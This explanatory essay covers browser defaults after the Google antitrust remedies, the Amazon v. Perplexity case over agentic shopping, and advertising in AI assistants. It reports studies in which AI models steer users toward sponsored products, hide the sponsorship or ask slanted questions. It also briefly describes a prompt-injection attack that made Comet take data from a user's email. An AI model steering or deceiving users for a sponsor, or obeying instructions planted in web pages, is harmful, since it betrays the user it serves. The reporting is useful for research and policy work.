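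Browser makers can also set different defaults in different versions of an operating system or in private mode. If Apple still keeps Google as the default everywhere, its old contract will seem a less important reason for that choice. But it will still be hard to tell whether Apple prefers Google's product or its payments.

Mehta ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results and advertisements while they develop their own systems. He refused to make Google sell Chrome or show choice screens. Most of the judgment took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years. In May, MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that Google hadn't yet had to share any data because a technical committee was still working out the conditions.

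The most disputed decision was to let the payments continue. Mehta agreed that a ban could encourage competition by forcing browser makers to look for money elsewhere. He admitted that Google could still pay more than its rivals, which might "blunt the effectiveness" of the other remedies. But he feared that a ban would badly hurt companies that relied on the payments, leading to worse or more expensive browsers and phones. He cited a study predicting that a ban would substantially reduce Google's market share but leave consumers worse off, because most of them prefer Google.

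That prediction makes sense in the short term. If Apple switched to Bing, some people who preferred Google would never get round to switching back. But the study didn't estimate what people might gain later if rivals used the extra searches to improve. Mehta also thought AI companies had enough money to compete for defaults, and said he would reconsider a ban if competition didn't recover.

### The appeal

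Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling, or at least the orders to share data and supply its competitors. The Justice Department and the states want the court to keep those orders and reconsider the refusal to ban payments.

The department's main argument is about the order in which a judge should consider remedies. In a 1961 case involving the chemical company du Pont, the Supreme Court held that a judge must first make sure a remedy will restore competition. The judge can choose the remedy that does the least harm to others only when several would work. The department says Mehta never decided whether competition could recover while the payments continued. He also found that the payments discouraged Apple from entering the search market, but didn't explain how his remedies would fix this.

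Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states as warning that Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

Their supporters include the American Antitrust Institute (2026), which argues that Mehta condemned the payments in one ruling and preserved them in the next. Google responds that it should never have lost. In October, MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quoted its argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws".

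The appeal court had not scheduled oral argument when the Justice Department filed its final brief on 21 October 2026. Both sides had asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The payments were therefore still legal in early December, and the appeal was undecided.

### Could Firefox survive without the money?

Mozilla opposes a ban on these payments. In August 2026, it warned the appeal court that losing them could force it to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", as MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026) reported. It argues that users would lose a browser that takes privacy seriously and large technology companies would gain even more power over the internet, according to TechCentral.ie (2026).

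Mozilla has an interest in giving this warning, but its financial accounts make it believable, because few companies could lose most of their revenue without drastic cuts. Mozilla could sell the default to Microsoft or another search company, as it did to Yahoo, but a buyer that didn't have to outbid Google could offer much less. Muhlheim testified that cuts could start a "downward spiral", in which Firefox became worse, lost users and then earned even less from search.

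The loss would also affect people who don't use Firefox. Without Gecko, the only major browser engines would be Google's and Apple's, and outsiders would have one fewer browser to compare with Chrome.

DuckDuckGo, another smaller browser maker, disagrees with Mozilla and filed a brief supporting the Justice Department and the states. It has its own interest in a ban, which could help its search engine win users from Google. Unlike Mozilla, it also builds its browser on other companies' engines, so its costs are much lower.

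The court might be able to protect Firefox without allowing payments to Apple. Mehta found in 2024 that Google's deals with browser makers other than Apple covered about 2.3% of American searches, compared with 28% for the Apple deal. An exemption for small browsers would therefore do little to protect Google's position. The U.S. Department of Justice accepts that a judge could choose a partial ban if it was enough to restore competition.

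Such an exemption would keep Firefox alive but still dependent on Google. Muhlheim agreed at the trial that Mozilla would be better off if another search company could match Google's quality and earnings, because Mozilla could then choose between two serious bidders. Supporters of a ban hope it would eventually produce such a company, but Mozilla fears that Firefox would run out of money first.

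## May a website refuse the software a user has chosen?

Even if Firefox had all the money it needed, people couldn't use it for online banking if their bank's website wouldn't open in it. Websites can block any software they recognise, so browser makers have often disguised their browsers as one another. AI agents have made this dispute more serious, because an agent that shops for someone can ignore the advertisements and recommendations that a shop earns money from.

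In August 2026, an American appeals court ruled that Perplexity, an AI company, probably didn't break anti-hacking law when its browser shopped on Amazon against Amazon's wishes. The ruling makes it harder for websites to sue the makers of such software, but it doesn't require them to allow the software on their sites.

### Why most browsers claim to be Mozilla

In the mid-1990s, Netscape's browser, code-named Mozilla, could display pages divided into frames. Some websites sent those pages only to browsers with "Mozilla" in their User-Agent line, the part of a request that names the software. Microsoft put "Mozilla" in Internet Explorer's line so that it would receive them too. Later browser makers did much the same, and Chrome's line on a Mac now includes "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit", "Gecko", "Chrome" and "Safari". Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former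 Mozilla engineer, explains that many sites search the line for a familiar name. A new browser whose line lacks such a name may get a worse page.

Some sites refused browsers deliberately. In October 2001, Microsoft turned away people who visited its MSN site using Opera and several other browsers and told them to get Internet Explorer, though it backed down after complaints. Today Vivaldi mostly sends websites the same identifying line as Chrome, and Brave often does something similar. This misleads websites, but it usually helps users, since both browsers can display whatever Chrome can.

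A false name doesn't help against a site that tests what the browser does. To detect an ad blocker, a page can include a harmless file with a name like "ads.js", which a filter list would probably block, and check whether it loaded. If it didn't, the page can hide the article until the reader turns off the blocker or pays. Ad blocker developers write rules to pass the test, and sites then change the test. In 2023, YouTube stepped up its efforts against ad blockers and stopped playing videos for some people who used them.

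### Google's plan to let websites check

These tests have a weakness from the website's point of view. The browser runs on the user's computer, so its maker or its user can change the answers it gives. In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have made some of those answers very hard to fake:

1. A script on the page asked the browser for proof that it was running in a trustworthy environment.
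2. The browser passed the request to an "attester", such as the company behind the device's operating system.
3. The attester checked the device and software and returned a digitally signed verdict.
4. The website checked the signature and decided how to treat the visitor.

The engineers wanted to help websites tell people from bots, catch cheats in online games and confirm that real people had seen an advertisement. They said the system wasn't meant to interfere with extensions. But a website that could require proof could also refuse anyone without it. Anyone who built or modified a browser might then have needed an attester's approval before people could use it on popular sites. The engineers considered having browsers withhold the proof from a small share of requests, so that websites couldn't rely on it, but they hadn't decided whether to do so.

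Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi all objected, and that November Google dropped the proposal in favour of a narrower one for web content shown inside Android apps. Educated Guesswork argues that such checks threaten the open web much more than copy protection, which applies only to video. The episode supports the structural view's warning that technical specifications can quietly settle who controls what. It also shows that public discussion, which is important in the bargain view, can stop such specifications.

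### How an agentic browser works

An agentic browser has a built-in AI system that can click, fill in forms and buy things at the user's instruction. Perplexity's Comet, released in 2025, is one of these. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined, divides it into three parts: an ordinary browser, an "Assistant" inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. If someone tells Comet to buy a 12-pack of kitchen roll from Amazon, it works roughly like this:

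1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it on the user's computer.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with the user's instruction.
3. An AI model on those servers chooses the next action, such as clicking on a particular product, and sends it back.
4. The Assistant clicks, and the browser sends Amazon the same request it would have sent if the user had clicked.
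5. The cycle repeats until the Assistant has finished the task or needs to ask the user something.

By this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The request comes from the user's own computer and includes the cookie that keeps the user signed in, so to Amazon it appears to come from a known customer. Comet also identifies itself as Chrome.

EFF adds that the user's Amazon password stays on the user's device. Amazon's lawyer objected in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. Both could be true, because companies often reserve rights they don't use, but users would have to take Perplexity's word that their passwords stay on their devices.

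A company that wants to build a different front end for a shop normally needs the shop's permission to use its API, which lets other companies' software request data. Amazon offers an API, but its terms forbid developers from imitating its shopping app. An agentic browser doesn't need an API because it uses the same pages and buttons as a person.

### Amazon's complaint

The dispute began before Comet existed. According to Kaba, Perplexity was placing orders for its users in November 2024, through a few Amazon accounts it managed itself. It stopped when Amazon objected, and agreed not to use AI agents in the store until the two companies had settled terms.

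In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet shopping in its store and asked Perplexity to make the agent identify itself. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked it. Kaba says that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version that got around the block.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, America's main anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. The federal law forbids intentionally "accessing" a computer without authorisation. Perplexity had already rejected Amazon's claims and accused the company of using its market dominance to stifle competition, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

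On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. She thought it was a close question, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). About a week later, a court temporarily allowed the agent to continue.

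### The appeal court's ruling

At the June hearing, the appeal judges struggled to find a suitable comparison. Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity compared its Assistant to Safari filling in a customer's address at the checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

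On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled Chesney's order. It found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The user had accessed them, with the Assistant's help, so the court didn't decide whose permission Perplexity needed. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. The judges took that to mean a person or a company, and held that the Assistant was only a tool. Perplexity is a company, but receiving screenshots and sending back instructions didn't amount to entering Amazon's servers.

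The judges also applied the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The same definition of access applies in civil and criminal cases, so a ruling for Amazon could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

Amazon had relied heavily on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. Power ran a website that brought people's social media accounts together on one page. With its users' permission, it also sent promotional messages through Facebook. Facebook told Power to stop and tried to block it, but Power carried on. The court held that Power had broken the anti-hacking law, because its users' permission wasn't enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own.

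That sounds a lot like Perplexity's behaviour. The judges distinguished the cases by which computers were involved. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer. The earlier court had also focused on permission and simply assumed that Power had accessed Facebook, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. *Power Ventures* therefore remains the law, and it could still apply to a company whose own servers contact a website after the company has been told to stop.

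The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They considered its claim that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price abstract, and its security concerns didn't persuade them. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes their view that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice". On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September.

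*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon had amended its complaint and accused Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon has yet to prove this, but it could matter a great deal because the ruling depended on the judges' understanding of how Comet works. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store.

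### What websites can still do

The judges considered only two anti-hacking laws, as applied to one product, at an early stage of the case. They expressly declined to create "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Rijo therefore overstates the ruling in summarising it as leaving websites with agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar".

The ruling gives agents no right to access websites, so websites can still block them by technical means, as Amazon did with Muse. If an agent's maker gets around a block, the website may be able to sue under another law, such as the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing certain technical protections.

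Contracts may be more useful to websites than hacking law. LinkedIn fought for years with hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn's site. In April 2022, the Ninth Circuit ruled that copying public pages probably wasn't hacking. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

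A website's terms also bind its users, and the judges noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through those terms. For instance, Amazon could close the accounts of customers who use Comet. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's head of product has threatened to ban people who experiment with automated access. A person who might lose years of messages or purchases has a good reason to give up an agent, even a legal one.

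In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman comments on McCarthy (2026) and asks whether Amazon could also sue its own customers. If the user is the one accessing the site, the user may also be the one liable. Few shops would want to do this, but the possibility means the ruling is not entirely good for users.

Website owners may also sue for trespass if automated visits burden their computers. In 2000, a court stopped a company from searching eBay's listings with software that produced about 1.5% of eBay's traffic. But California's Supreme Court later required evidence of damage to the computers or interference with them, and an agent buying one pack of kitchen roll is unlikely to cause either.

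The ruling protects agents less clearly if they run on a company's own servers. OpenAI's Operator, released in 2025, ran this way, in a remote browser that the user watched and could take over. The judges also left open whether the company would count as accessing the site if its agent acted with less direction from the user.

This line between computers is convenient for courts but has little to do with whom the agent serves. At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping would stop if someone cut Comet's connection to Perplexity, so the user couldn't be acting alone. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could put a smaller AI model on the user's computer, and the shopping would continue without the connection. Amazon would presumably still object. Conversely, a company could send a browser commands that had nothing to do with the user's wishes, and every request would still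 come from the user's computer. A company that runs a loyal agent on its own servers could therefore face more legal risk than one whose disloyal agent runs on the user's computer.

### Why websites want to refuse agents

Amazon's most respectable reason is security. AI models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from other text they read, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, which is called prompt injection. Researchers at Brave showed that when a user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, instructions hidden in the page could make Comet take information from the user's email. On Amazon, a dishonest seller might put instructions in a product photograph. If the agent then bought the wrong thing, Amazon would probably have to handle the complaint and refund.

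Educated Guesswork acknowledges the danger but notes that ordinary browsers have serious security flaws too, and doubts that the danger alone explains the lawsuit. That's a fair point, although prompt injection may take criminals much less effort than finding a new flaw in Chrome.

Amazon's request that agents identify themselves is also reasonable. A shop that knows it is dealing with software can watch for unusual orders or ask the customer to confirm a purchase. Perplexity had a practical reason to refuse, since Amazon could have used the identification to block Comet. But disguising Comet also prevented Amazon from taking milder precautions.

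Agents can also burden websites. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent may produce 20 times as much traffic as a person doing the same task. So far, most of the load from AI has come from software that collects text to train models. By one estimate from Cloudflare's data, such software produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting for users. A website that can't tell the two apart may sensibly block both.

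An agent can also skip the "sponsored" products that sellers pay Amazon to put near the top of its search results. Amazon says that it designs its store carefully and that Comet spoils the experience, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. Some customers would miss that option. But anyone who tells Comet to shop on Amazon has chosen to do without at least part of Amazon's design, and might be glad to avoid the advertisements.

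For a small publisher, the loss could be much more serious. If agents read its articles and people never visit, it can't sell advertising or persuade readers to subscribe. It might then close its pages to agents, as Nottingham's bargain view would predict.

### The argument for the user's choice

EFF, Mozilla and their allies argue that anti-hacking law is the wrong tool for these problems, because it would give companies a veto over the software people use to read public pages. A website could threaten the makers of password managers or of screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. In 2020, Facebook threatened the developers of a small browser that let people change how Facebook looked.

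They also think companies would use the veto against competitors. Amazon's own AI shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, whereas an independent agent can check other shops. EFF cites an estimate that restrictions on comparing air fares cost American travellers $7.3 billion a year. The figure comes from a different industry, but it shows why a shop might not want customers to use an assistant that compares prices.

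The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, argued in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that a broad reading of the law could make it a crime for journalists and researchers to investigate large websites with automated tools. They usually use these tools to do things a person could do by hand, but much more slowly. Researchers studying Airbnb, for example, used them to show that hosts were less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. The institute later called the ruling "a win for user control", whatever people thought of Perplexity.

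These are good reasons not to treat the makers of agents as hackers. They don't show that a shop must serve every agent, and some don't fully fit Amazon's case. EFF stressed that most Amazon pages are public, for instance, but an agent has to use a customer's account to buy something. The appeal court avoided this problem by deciding the case based on who had accessed the site.

### Will large platforms fight agents anyway?

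Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, argue that the largest websites have little choice but to counteract AI agents. Companies such as Google and Amazon earn money by controlling what people see and selling the best positions to advertisers, and they learn from what people click on. An agent that chooses for the user threatens both advantages, and its maker could eventually sell those positions itself.

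Lin and colleagues think platforms' obvious responses to agents won't be enough. A platform can build its own agent, but people want agents that work across many services. It can restrict its API or charge for it, but an agent like Comet doesn't use the API. That leaves blocking or disrupting agents, perhaps by changing pages in ways that confuse software but people don't notice. Lin and colleagues predict such tactics but do not recommend them.

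Amazon's behaviour fits the prediction fairly well. It promotes Rufus, restricts its API and blocks outside agents. But the paper is mostly an argument about incentives, and its evidence is thin. For example, it cites a fall in Google's share of searches to below 90%, which could have other causes. Platforms might also benefit from agents that bring them more sales, particularly if they can agree on how to share the income. Lin and colleagues accept this and describe disruption as possible but not inevitable, which is a weaker claim than their title.

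They also warn that an agent's maker may have its own commercial interests, so users wouldn't necessarily benefit if agents prevailed over platforms.

### What fair rules might look like

Pattison and colleagues want to replace this contest with rules based on three principles. The first, delegation, is that people should normally be able to use an agent wherever they are entitled to go themselves. The second, transparency, would require agents to identify themselves and show that a user had authorised them, and would require websites to disclose which agents they blocked and why. Under the third, websites could restrict agents only in proportion to concrete risks, such as fraud or overloaded servers, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked.

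Under these rules, both companies in the Amazon case would have had to behave differently. Perplexity couldn't have passed Comet off as Chrome. Amazon could have limited how quickly agents loaded pages or made customers confirm their orders, but it would have needed evidence of a real danger to keep them out altogether. It couldn't have blocked Comet merely to protect Rufus.

Pattison and colleagues also suggest that protecting advertising income may not be a good enough reason to block agents, since the law lets people use ad blockers. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because websites may refuse to show articles to people who use ad blockers, and many sites depend on being able to do so. The researchers accept restrictions based on cost and hope that agents will eventually make small payments for what they read, but publishers need income before such a system exists.

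Their case for delegation is also incomplete. They accept that a website may stop customers from lending their accounts to other people, who might otherwise pay for access. They think an AI agent is different because it gains nothing. But the company that runs the agent may gain subscriptions, data and influence over where people shop, which is much of what worries Amazon.

The principles also depend on one another. Today, identifying itself mostly makes an agent easier to block, so its maker has good reason to disguise it, and websites have good reason to distrust software that hides what it is. A rule that required agents to identify themselves without limiting how websites could use that information would give websites most of the power.

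## What changes when the user's agent is an AI system

An agent that every website lets in may still not serve its user well. Like a browser, an AI agent stands between people and the companies that want to sell them things. But a browser mostly shows people their options, whereas an agent chooses among them. In experiments, AI models often favoured sponsored products when their instructions encouraged it, and most people didn't notice. This shows what a company could do with an assistant, but not that the main assistants do it now.

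### Buying a blender with a browser and with an agent

Suppose someone wants a good blender for under $100. In a browser, they search for "best blender" and get a mix of labelled advertisements and ordinary links. They open a few shops, compare blenders and buy one. Browsers follow published standards for fetching and displaying pages, so another browser would show nearly the same shops, prices and labels.

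With an AI agent, the person asks for a good blender under $100. The agent has to work out what "good" means, decide where to look, read the listings and discard all but one. No standard covers how it should choose, and much of the work often happens on its maker's servers.

| | Browser | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the shop? | The person, from results that a search engine ranked | The agent, often from options the person never sees |
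| Who could pay to influence the choice? | Advertisers, the default search engine, and sellers who buy better positions in a shop | All of these, and anyone who pays the agent's maker for advertising or sales |
| What could the person notice? | Labelled ads, rival products and other shops' prices | The chosen product, its price and the agent's explanation |

People using browsers already rely on search engines to choose for them, and few look beyond the first page of results. But that page still shows several alternatives, while an agent may show none.

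Asking the user for approval before paying solves only part of the problem. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini can operate food and taxi apps on some phones, with the user confirming the order. This lets the user catch a wrong address or a surprising price, but it doesn't show whether the restaurant next door was cheaper.

The loyalty test is also harder to apply. Researchers could compare Chrome and Firefox by recording which cookies each one sent. An AI agent may answer the same request differently each time, or tailor its answer to the user, so one poor recommendation proves little. Researchers have to repeat the request many times, and the company can change the model on its servers before they finish.

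### How the assistants make money

OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and also shows ads in it. In January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, the company promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would always offer a way to avoid seeing ads. It began testing them in America the next month, for adults using the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the current conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks.

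OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's total revenue had already passed an annual rate of $20 billion at the end of 2025, so it doesn't depend on advertising the way Google does.

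OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers is easier to believe because separate systems write the answers and choose the ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the ad system turns the conversation into searches for suitable ads, and a language model then proposes candidate ads. Users can't inspect any of this, but outsiders could partly check it by asking the same questions many times from accounts with and without ads.

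In September, OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents". OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes them as agents sponsored by businesses that people can talk to after clicking on an ad. Such an agent works for the business, so people need to understand that they are no longer talking to their own assistant.

Google is adding ads to AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google announced ads in ten more countries in October and, in America, also began showing them after follow-up questions. Google promises clear labels, and says that questions in AI Mode are three times as long as ordinary searches, which gives it more to match ads to. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes a single answer with four sponsored placements, two weeks after Google said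 that AI Mode earns less. Google's separate Gemini app may be next. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google is hiring a director of engineering to build ads that draw on several messages in a chat.

Anthropic has rejected advertising in its assistant, Claude. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* says that the company earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, and gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would look for causes such as stress, while one with ads would have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic also argues that advertising tends to spread through a product once the company has revenue targets to meet. But it does not rule out changing its policy, and promises only to explain why if it does.

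Anthropic's position on ads resembles Apple's on third-party cookies. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so it gives up less by refusing ads than a company with a billion users, most of whom pay nothing. Anthropic also helps shops build their own agents, as its *Building commerce agents with Claude* describes, so copies of the same model could one day act for both the buyer and the seller in a single sale.

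Perplexity moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. It introduced ads in 2024, and in 2025 its chief executive said that one reason for building Comet, its agentic browser, was to learn more about users in order to show them more relevant ads. By early 2026 it was phasing ads out because it feared they would make people distrust its answers. This modestly supports the market view, since the company seems to have expected users to care.

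Commissions are another source of income. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy from some shops without leaving ChatGPT and charged those shops a fee on each sale. OpenAI said the fee didn't affect which products ChatGPT recommended. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI's reason was convenience, which is plausible, but the rule also favoured shops that paid OpenAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic pledges to keep Claude ad free* points out that Anthropic could also earn money from purchases Claude handles. A shopping assistant without ads can therefore still have a commercial interest in where its users shop.

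Companies also pay to have their AI systems placed as defaults, as they do with search engines. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that Google had been paying Samsung since January to install Gemini on its phones. The American court's remedies still allow such payments but forbid exclusive deals. Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Google's models would support a new version of Siri, and Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year for them. Because Apple is the paying customer in that arrangement, it has less reason to direct its users' attention to Google.

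Agentic browsers combine several of these models. Perplexity made Comet free in October 2025 and sells subscriptions to people who want more. Google added an agent to Chrome in January 2026, offering it first to paying subscribers in America. Platformer's *The AI browser wars are about to begin* explained in 2025 that Chrome's address bar had helped Google by encouraging people to search more, and that many AI companies wanted browsers because they hoped to gain a similar position for tasks.

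Even a loyal agent could cause trouble for websites. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a conflict in which publishers want agents to pass on their ads, users want answers without ads, and agents' makers gain nothing from showing other companies' ads. An agent could replace a publisher's ads with its maker's. Users would see about as much advertising as before, but the publisher would lose the income from its ads.

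### Do models favour sponsored products?

AI systems often act against the user's interests when the company running them wants them to. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in situations where the user's interests conflicted with the company's. As a travel assistant, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored flight 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as another. When the user had already decided what to buy, OpenAI's GPT 5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 94% of the time. Qwen 3 Next, a Chinese model, concealed prices in 24% of comparisons that were unfavourable to the sponsor.

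The models varied a lot. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel blog's account of the study, says that 18 of the 23 chose the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, GPT 5.1 chose it 50% of the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. But Claude 4.5 Opus concealed the sponsorship every time, so a model that steers people less isn't necessarily more honest about it. Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed rich (64.1%) than to others (48.6%).

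The blog's objection is that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, which is true on the route it discusses, from New York to Mumbai with one stop. This weakens the claim that each expensive recommendation harmed the user, but it doesn't explain why sponsorship is mentioned so rarely or why the user's apparent wealth matters so much.

Users can resist this kind of steering surprisingly easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of the experiment on twelve models, with 100 trials for each combination of model and task, and got results close to the original. It then tested several things a user could say. The most effective, a roughly twenty-word request for a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero on two from OpenAI. A table probably helps because it shows the alternatives and their prices. But users have to know to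 ask for one, and someone who sends an agent to buy a blender may never see a recommendation before the purchase.

A model can also steer someone through the questions it asks, without saying anything false. If a sponsored blender is quiet but weak, the agent can ask how much noise matters and never mention power. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this in 40 simulated shopping cases. The model that made the final choice picked the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions and in 70% after questions aimed at that product's strengths. The change in questions left the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none, though every choice stayed within the budget. Merely mentioning the platform's commercial incentive to the model that asked the questions did not change the final choices. Because the shoppers were simulated, the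 size of the effect on real people could be quite different.

AI models favour some brands even when nobody pays for the recommendation. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) asked three assistants for recommendations on many topics. For telephone companies, two of them put Verizon in their top five in 88.0% and 85.5% of answers, and the third included T-Mobile in 93.2%. These preferences may simply reflect what people write online about the companies. Still, if millions of people use the same assistant, a small preference could shift a lot of business from one company to another.

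There is less evidence about whether assistants favour their own makers' products. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 72 experiments, including word-association tasks in which models overwhelmingly matched good qualities with their own names, companies and chief executives. When the researchers told a model it was a different model, its preference shifted to the new name. A company might therefore produce some favouritism just by telling its assistant who made it. But associating a company with pleasant words is very different from recommending its headphones, so a shopping test could give different results.

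Shops can influence agents too. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) placed agents in a mock shop with eight products on each page and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents tended to avoid products marked "Sponsored" and favour those marked "Overall Pick". They also preferred products in the top row. The shop decides which product gets the "Overall Pick" label, so it could still steer an agent that seems loyal to the user because it avoids sponsored products. Advertisers may also reach agents through tool servers, which are outside programs that supply agents with information or functions. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies tool servers that return ads along with their results.

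### Do people notice?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used a search engine, and others used a chatbot that ran on one of three American models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) or two Chinese ones (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

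| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

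The last column shows what share of the books people named as promoted were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero. Only 22.3% of people in the main persuasion group noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had promoted.

Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the model to argue for particular books had a large effect, and the five models didn't differ significantly. Labels and a warning hardly helped, since the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was small enough to be chance. This suggests that OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers matters more than its promise to label them.

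The experiment measured influence better than harm. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, a sponsored book was on average no worse than any other. People in the persuasion groups were about as willing as the rest to keep their book instead of taking $1. When Salvi and colleagues told them what had happened, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. Choosing a free book is also a low-stakes decision. People might be more careful when choosing a mortgage, or they might rely on the assistant more because mortgages are harder to understand.

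People also can't rely on a noticeable drop in answer quality to tell when an AI system is inserting ads. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to include ads in their replies lowered their scores on some standard tests by only about 2%.

All this is a serious problem for the market view. Pop-ups annoyed people, so they looked for browsers and toolbars that blocked them, but few people will leave an assistant over steering they can't see. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of assistants that sell both ads and subscriptions, gives one reason a company might limit its ads. The better an assistant becomes, the more its users lose when ads interfere with it, so a company that also sells subscriptions risks driving away people who might have paid. But a better assistant also understands what people want to buy, which makes its ads more valuable. The risk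 to subscriptions restrains a company only if users can tell that the ads are interfering.

### Memory makes leaving harder

Bookmarks and passwords are easy to move to a new browser, but a personal AI agent may hold much more information about its user, such as their shoe size, a nut allergy, how they like to word a complaint, and which hotels they regretted. ChatGPT has been able to draw on past conversations since April 2025. An agent becomes more helpful with each month of use, which makes a new one look worse by comparison.

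The information an assistant builds up about its user could weaken one of the better remedies for the power of defaults, which is having people try an alternative. In the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues, a third of the Google users who tried Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it. Someone who tries a new assistant for two weeks is comparing it with one that has two years of information about them, so they may go back even if the new one is better.

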